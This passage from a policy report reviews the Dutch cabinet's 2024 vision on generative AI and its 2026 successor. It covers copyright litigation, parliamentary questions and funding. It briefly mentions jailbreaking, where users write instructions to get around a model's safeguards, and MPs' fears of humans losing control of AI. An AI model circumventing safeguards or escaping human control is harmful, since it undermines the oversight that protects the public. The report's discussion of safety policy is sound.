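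The vision goes further than the Act, even for the simple version of the chatbot. Its principles would add conditions on the origin of training data and require periodic bias tests, open-source software where possible and probably an official whom residents can still reach. In January 2024 none of this bound the municipality, and the internal rules for civil servants did not yet cover it.

In 2026, the left-wing party PRO asked how the cabinet would make it completely clear to people using government chatbots, including municipal ones, that no human is answering. The Act has required this disclosure since August, but the AP cannot yet enforce it. Neither the Act nor the vision settles who must pay for the damage if a chatbot gives a resident the wrong deadline for a permit.

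### Privacy and competition

The AI Act leaves privacy law intact. The rules on personal data apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, both when a developer trains a model and when someone uses it. The cabinet does not answer the difficult question of whether developers may train on personal data that they collect from the internet on a large scale. It considers this a task for the AP, which is independent, and points to a task force on ChatGPT in which the European privacy regulators work together. The cabinet had already restricted what civil servants could use because of its own doubts about privacy.

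Privacy law can also hinder the bias tests the cabinet wants. Testing whether a model disadvantages people of a certain ethnic origin often requires data on ethnic origin, which organisations may process only under strict conditions. The omnibus widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This should make that part of the vision easier to carry out.

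The AI Act leaves a larger gap on market power. It regulates the risks of systems and models but does not limit the size of the companies behind them. To address dependence on a handful of American companies, the cabinet therefore looks to ordinary competition law and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets extra rules for the largest online platforms, or "gatekeepers". These include requirements to make their services work with those of competitors and bans on using power in one market to win another.

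According to the cabinet, some AI applications may already fall under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), and the EU can extend the law's scope after market research. The DMA as adopted applies to listed types of service, such as search engines, operating systems and virtual assistants, and generative AI is not listed as a separate type. The law is therefore easier to apply to a chatbot inside a gatekeeper's search engine than to a model that a company sells on its own. The cabinet does not say whether it wants the law extended.

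### Copyright

The cabinet was most uncertain about copyright. Developers copy very large numbers of texts and images to train their models, and copying a protected work normally requires permission. EU law makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections to find patterns. The exception applies if the developer has lawful access to the work and the rightholder has not reserved the right to copy it for this purpose. For works on the internet, the reservation must be machine-readable, for example in a website's metadata.

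Lawmakers adopted the copyright exception in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, so it was unclear whether it covered the training of generative models. In the vision, the cabinet left this question to the courts, but it saw a realistic possibility that developers infringe copyright, because they may lack lawful access or ignore rights holders' reservations.

By June 2024 the government had taken a position, telling MPs that training "probably" falls under the exception, provided the developer meets both conditions. It also defended the rule that AI output has no copyright protection of its own. It argued that copyright exists to reward human creators and encourage them to make more, and that neither reason applies to a machine. The EU Court of Justice had not yet ruled on training because no relevant case was before it.

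A court in Budapest has since referred four questions to the EU Court of Justice in a case that Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news sites, brought against Google over its chatbot Gemini. Two questions concern training and two concern the chatbot's answers. On 3 November 2026, an advocate general gave the Court a non-binding opinion.

In the *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Maciej Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union not to answer the questions about training. He saw no evidence that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles. He also thought that training is not an "online use" of press articles, which is what the publishers' special right covers.

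Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, nevertheless discusses training at length and concludes that it involves copying protected works. He then tests the mining exception against the general limits on copyright exceptions, under which an exception must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the rightholder. He finds no reason in these limits to interpret the mining exception differently. This seems to support the cabinet's "probably".

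He is stricter about answers. Gemini can look up news articles when a user asks a question and use them in its reply. In certain circumstances this can infringe the rights of press publishers, which is why Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presented the opinion as bad news for the company. If the Court agrees, the municipal chatbot would carry little legal risk from publishers if it looked up only the municipality's own pages, but more if it searched the news.

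Schrepel (2026) criticises the opinion in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counting 34 assumptions about the market, 18 of them without a source. The most important is that publishers can bargain with companies like Google, but no competition authority has found that they can. If he is correct, a stronger legal right for publishers may bring them little money as long as the market power that the cabinet left to competition law remains. The Court had not yet ruled when he wrote in mid-November. If it follows Szpunar in rejecting the questions about training, another case will have to settle the point on which the cabinet wrote "probably".

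## Reception and the new cabinet vision of 2026

MPs from eight parties submitted written questions about the vision on 16 February 2024, covering copyright and many other subjects. State Secretary Van Huffelen answered them on 27 June. By then the EU had adopted the AI Act, so she could refer to a finished law, but she could promise little new policy because a new cabinet was to take office within a week.

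### Questions from parliament

GroenLinks-PvdA was the most critical. Its MPs found the account of opportunities and risks extensive but saw no clear choice between them. They wanted far-reaching regulation of the market behind AI models before anyone made full use of the opportunities. According to the Tweede Kamer's published record, Van Huffelen replied that the AI Act requires AI systems and models to be safe and to respect fundamental rights before they enter the market. That claim is too broad, because the Act has few requirements for most chatbots. She also pointed to existing instruments such as the IAMA, but did not say which opportunities the cabinet would give up or whether it agreed that regulation should come first.

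The party also found the vision vague on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and asked whether the government was developing a strategy for it. Van Huffelen answered that scientists agree AGI does not exist yet but disagree about whether and when it will. She listed the monitoring already announced in the vision and the model evaluations under the AI Act, but did not mention a strategy.

Some narrower questions got better answers. GroenLinks-PvdA supported the rule "open source, unless" but asked when the "unless" applied. Van Huffelen explained that it covers cases where openness weakens a system's safety too much or makes misuse easier. She said organisations should consider how well the model's safeguards prevent illegal output and the context in which they will use the model. This answer is more useful than the vision itself to an official choosing between an open and a closed model.

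The party asked whether growing dependence on foreign technology giants contradicted the wish for strategic autonomy. Van Huffelen argued that if Dutch organisations stopped buying foreign models, they would miss out on the newest technology and the innovation that builds on it, which would weaken their competitive position and so reduce autonomy. This is a good reason not to stop abruptly, but it would also justify dependence for as long as European models lag behind.

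GroenLinks-PvdA expected the cabinet to have an opinion on who is responsible for harmful output, a question the vision leaves open. Van Huffelen wrote that responsibility should lie with the party able to take it on, and listed duties from the AI Act. The MPs had asked her to compare the developer, the organisation and the user, but she did not.

GroenLinks-PvdA got no answer when it asked for a guarantee that the extra profits from generative AI would benefit workers. The question appears in the questions as the Tweede Kamer first published them, but the published answers skip from number 15 to number 17.

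NSC, a centrist party founded in 2023, did get an answer on a similar point. It doubted the vision's suggestion that higher productivity would lead to a fair distribution of wealth and more free time. Van Huffelen conceded that fair distribution is not automatic and depends on wage negotiations, taxes and benefits. On free time, she cited a study by the economic research agency CPB that shows a long-term trend towards shorter working weeks. But she added that, because of staff shortages and an ageing population, the cabinet saw a need for people to work more hours where possible, which is hard to reconcile with the promise of more free time.

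NSC was also worried about extreme risks, describing scenarios in which people lose their grip on AI, with consequences ranging from social disruption to an existential threat. It wanted an international AI strategy based on these risks, similar to the one for cyber security, and an inventory of measures to limit the damage from future advanced AI. Van Huffelen referred to the AI Act, the United Nations and the international AI safety summits. At the first summit, in November 2023, several large companies had promised access to their next models for audits before release, and some had since given it to AI safety institutes. In the vision, the government promises to argue for such audits, but Van Huffelen gave examples of what companies had done and did not describe any Dutch proposal.

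She did not respond directly to the request for a strategy, but the government later started developing one. In a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the government described a race between the United States and China, with huge investments aimed at being the first to achieve a breakthrough such as AGI.

The VVD asked how the government would deal with the energy use of generative AI in the short term, while the power grid was congested. Van Huffelen answered that the congestion was a given in the short term, that equipment was becoming more efficient, and that a study would follow that year. She had no short-term plan. NSC asked whether Dutch data centres and the grid could support a mature AI sector. She referred the party to her answers to the VVD and GroenLinks-PvdA, which contain no estimate.

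The VVD also asked whether the Data Protection Authority (AP) had enough capacity to enforce privacy law. Van Huffelen said the AP's budget was about 41 million euros in 2024 and promised to raise the question in talks with the regulator, but she did not say whether the money was enough.

D66, a liberal party, wanted more encouragement of AI and asked for a clearer position in favour of its use in health care, where the vision both promotes AI and calls it potentially undesirable. Van Huffelen did not clarify the position, repeating that health care needs a balance between careful use and room to experiment. When D66 asked what research labs on the ethical and legal aspects of AI had achieved apart from the partnerships themselves, she mentioned more than 70 participating organisations and the questions they were studying, but no results.

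In answer to D66's question about money, she said that AiNed, a national investment programme for AI, had 160.5 million euros, plus 44 million on conditions. Both amounts were legally committed, unlike a reservation of 63 million euros for developing AI products for schools. D66 also asked how regulators could find out what data developers had used to train a closed model. She replied that the AP can demand information and enter business premises, which establishes its legal power but leaves open whether it has the staff to use it.

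When BBB, a rural party, asked for figures, Van Huffelen cited the International Monetary Fund's estimate that AI affects about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies. In roughly half of these jobs, people are likely to keep essential tasks and may benefit from AI. The other half, very roughly 30 per cent of all jobs, face a higher risk of falling demand and lower pay. She could not say how many people would need retraining, which was reasonable given the uncertainty.

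BBB also asked for the guidelines that civil servants use in practice, and explicitly not the general one from the vision. Van Huffelen referred to the general position for central government and wrote that several ministries were developing their own guidelines, but she did not send any of these. She was more open about whether the government can keep out unwanted AI, and acknowledged that there was no watertight defence against "jailbreaking", in which users write instructions to get around a model's safeguards.

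The CDA asked when the House would receive the Dutch law implementing the AI Act. Van Huffelen expected to send it in 2025, which proved too optimistic. The CDA also asked how the cabinet would check that regulators had enough expertise and money. Van Huffelen pointed to the existing periodic evaluations.

The left-wing SP got the weakest reply. The party considered it unlawful and unjust for technology companies to train models on the work of artists, who then lose income to those models. When it asked whether artists had enough protection, Van Huffelen described unemployment benefit and social assistance. The SP also asked whether people should always be able to reach a human in government easily, and she mentioned about 700 information points that help people with digital government. These are useful but do not guarantee that a resident who gets stuck with a chatbot can speak to an official.

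Volt, the pro-European party led by Laurens Dassen, complimented the cabinet on an extensive and ambitious vision but found that it paid too little attention to existential risk. Van Huffelen acknowledged the long-term threat and cited a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which, she wrote, a majority put the chance of human extinction above 5 per cent. "At least 5 per cent" would have been more accurate, and the researchers were also asked about a permanent and severe loss of human power. She saw no need to change the vision, because research into safer models, international agreements and monitoring help against both current and future risks. This argument is sound, but it does not cover measures that only make sense for extreme risks, such as a limit on how capable a model may become.

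Dassen's party also asked whether the cabinet had fully carried out his motion for an analysis of the effects of AI on each ministry. Van Huffelen replied that, because the motion was broad, the cabinet had dealt with it "in various ways", through the vision, the Rathenau Instituut's scan and the request for advice on work. None of the three analyses the effects ministry by ministry.

### Among the first in the EU?

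Volt asked what the cabinet had adopted from like-minded countries and where it had departed from their standards. Van Huffelen wrote that the cabinet had analysed several strategies, including the British one, and that the Netherlands and the United Kingdom both stress infrastructure and monitoring. She did not name any departures. She claimed that the Netherlands was one of the first EU member states with a vision specifically on generative AI, and that this put it at the forefront of governing the technology within the EU.

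The claim about timing is plausible, mainly because it concerns only generative AI, while most national strategies cover AI as a whole. France appointed a committee on generative AI in September 2023, but the committee did not report until March 2024. However, Van Huffelen did not compare the Netherlands with any other member state, so her answer does not prove the claim.

The claim about governance is weaker, because the main rules for developers of generative AI are the same in every member state. A country could publish its vision later and still supervise AI better.

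### Reactions outside parliament

The clearest criticism from outside parliament came from people whose work developers use as training data. NDP Nieuwsmedia, the association of news publishers, thought the vision paid too little attention to the effect of generative AI on the supply of news. When BBB raised the subject, Van Huffelen denied that the cabinet had overlooked copyright infringement, and told publishers to organise themselves well and enforce their rights through the civil courts. Her answer addressed only part of the complaint, because a chatbot that answers questions about the news can draw readers away from newspapers even if its developer respects copyright.

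BBB had also asked how far the cabinet had involved news organisations in making the vision. Van Huffelen mentioned an ethics session at the broadcaster RTL. She did not say that officials had consulted the publishers' association.

The Kunstenbond, a union for artists and other creative workers, published a position paper on generative AI on 8 February 2024, three weeks after the vision. The union called for a levy and was exploring a lawsuit over unlawful training. The SP asked for a detailed response, and Van Huffelen replied that EU law does not require a levy, that no member state had one, and that the discussion belonged at EU level. Artists who object to training can reserve their rights, but only for the future. The reservation does not affect lawful copies that developers have already made, and in her view it is technically impossible to make a model unlearn what it has learned.

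MPs used the Rathenau Instituut's scan to assess the cabinet's plans, although the institute had published it before the vision. Volt wrote that, according to the institute, policy did too little about discrimination, competition, working conditions, safety and disinformation. Van Huffelen corrected this, saying the institute had called it a "real possibility" that policy would fall short. She was right about the wording, but the institute had concluded from this possibility that action was necessary, and the cabinet had proposed no additional measures on competition.

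A search found no separate assessment of the vision by the AP, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, the employers' body VNO-NCW or the trade union federation FNV, and no detailed academic review. Bits of Freedom, VNO-NCW and FNV had been on the sounding board and may have raised their objections there.

### The cabinet vision of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, Willemijn Aerdts, state secretary for digital economy and sovereignty, sent parliament a new 28-page vision that covers all AI. Its subtitle means "choosing AI for everyone". Its purpose also differs from that of the earlier vision. In January 2024 the cabinet wrote that it was focusing in particular on how generative AI affects society. *Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opens with the country's position: companies and countries are investing on a large scale, and today's choices determine how much influence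 the Netherlands keeps.

| | January 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Generative AI | All AI |
| Lead | Interior Ministry, with Economic Affairs and Education | Economic Affairs |
| Structure | Four principles and six lines of action | Three pillars and five priority sectors |
| Main amount | 13.5 million euros for GPT-NL | 120 million euros for a European AI project |
| Foreign dependence | Open models, European cooperation and competition law | More Dutch and European capacity, and partnerships with "middle powers" |
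| Advanced AI | Arguing for international audits and rules on model weights | Exploring an AI safety institute |

The new vision's three pillars are responsible development and use, access to advanced technology, and a transition in line with public values, according to *Kabinet kiest eigen AI-koers met 120 miljoen euro* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology news site IO+. Public values were also the starting point in 2024. The article mostly summarises the cabinet's plans and does not mention the 2024 vision, its principles or its unfinished actions. Several of the new plans nevertheless address complaints MPs made at the time.

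GroenLinks-PvdA had found that the 2024 vision lacked choices. In the 2026 vision, the cabinet selects five sectors in which it expects the greatest benefits: health care, energy, food production, security and high-tech industry. It is less specific about limits. It acknowledges that not everything technically possible is desirable, but the AI Act remains the legal framework, and people will be able to discuss the limits of AI on a government website in 2027 and 2028. In 2024, the cabinet had also left difficult limits to public debate.

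D66 had complained that the six lines of action contained little for start-ups. The cabinet now wants a digital marketplace for tested AI applications, more joint purchasing by public bodies, and better financing through two new institutions, one for disruptive innovation and one for investment. For news publishers, it plans a "media pact" with public and private media that will also cover how AI systems use journalism, though the details are still missing.

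Plans for computing power and data centres include an AI factory in Groningen, which will give companies, researchers and public bodies access to powerful computers. These plans will follow in early 2027, about three years after NSC asked its question about capacity.

#### Money and dependence

In its headline, IO+ presents the 120 million euros as the basis of an independent Dutch course. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China*, reports that this is the only funding figure in the vision and that the cabinet had already set the money aside in September. The money is available from 2027 for Dutch participation in an EU-wide AI project. The amount is almost nine times what GPT-NL received, but less than the 160.5 million euros for AiNed that Van Huffelen mentioned in 2024. The cabinet writes that infrastructure, talent and research need more "targeted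 and structural investment", but does not say how much.

Dassen, whose party had praised the ambition of the first vision, called the new one a "toothless tiger" because it had no budget. This is a fair criticism of the plans for infrastructure and talent, but some other measures, such as joint purchasing, do not need much money.

The cabinet still aims for open strategic autonomy rather than complete technological independence. It wants the Netherlands to have enough knowledge and capacity to keep its access to crucial technology. The country's strongest asset is ASML, which makes lithography machines. The cabinet also wants to work with other EU countries and with Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

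The cabinet also wants "stable and predictable relations" with the United States and China, and the Netherlands has joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chips, computing power and AI infrastructure. Membership may secure the supply of technology, but it will not make the country less dependent on the United States. Joining makes sense if the cabinet mainly fears losing access to technology, and less sense if it fears American influence over what Dutch organisations can do with AI.

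In *Reactie op de initiatiefnota ‘Hoe de politiek richting moet geven aan AI’* (2026), its September reply to a policy paper by Dassen, the cabinet agreed that the impact of AI would only grow, and wanted to use the opportunities while keeping control of the consequences. This is much the same balance as in 2024. *Reactie op het AI Deltaplan en het rapport Europe2031* (2026), which came out on the same day as the new vision, is more urgent. It responds to a national AI strategy that makes concrete recommendations and to a scenario about what could happen if Europe's AI strategy is not ambitious enough. Both argue that the Netherlands and Europe must act now to keep control of their own future, a message the cabinet calls important. The two letters suggest that the cabinet's position has changed mostly in urgency and emphasis since 2024, and the budget does not yet reflect that change.

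#### Security and advanced AI

National security is more prominent in the 2026 vision than in the 2024 one, which treated it as one of many risks to society. In December 2024, the Dutch intelligence services AIVD and MIVD and the national counter-terrorism coordinator NCTV published *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie*, an analysis of how states, hackers, terrorists, extremists and criminals misuse or could misuse AI. The 2026 vision covers both managing security threats and developing AI in the security sector. The cabinet is working on a digital resilience programme and supports Prometheus, an initiative for AI-based cybersecurity tools.

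MPs also kept asking about AI that outperforms people. In June 2026 the House committee on public expenditure asked what the government would do if AI became smarter than humans, and at what point it would stop further development or regulate it more strictly. In the answers sent by the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, Aerdts first explained that AI is gradually improving at more and more tasks. If so, there may be no obvious moment to intervene, and the government would have to decide in advance which abilities it considers too dangerous.

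A safety institute could help with this by testing models and identifying new risks. The cabinet is exploring whether to set one up, modelled on the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. An advisory report on the institute is due in December 2026. In the 2024 vision, the cabinet was likewise exploring whether to set up the advisory body on AI.
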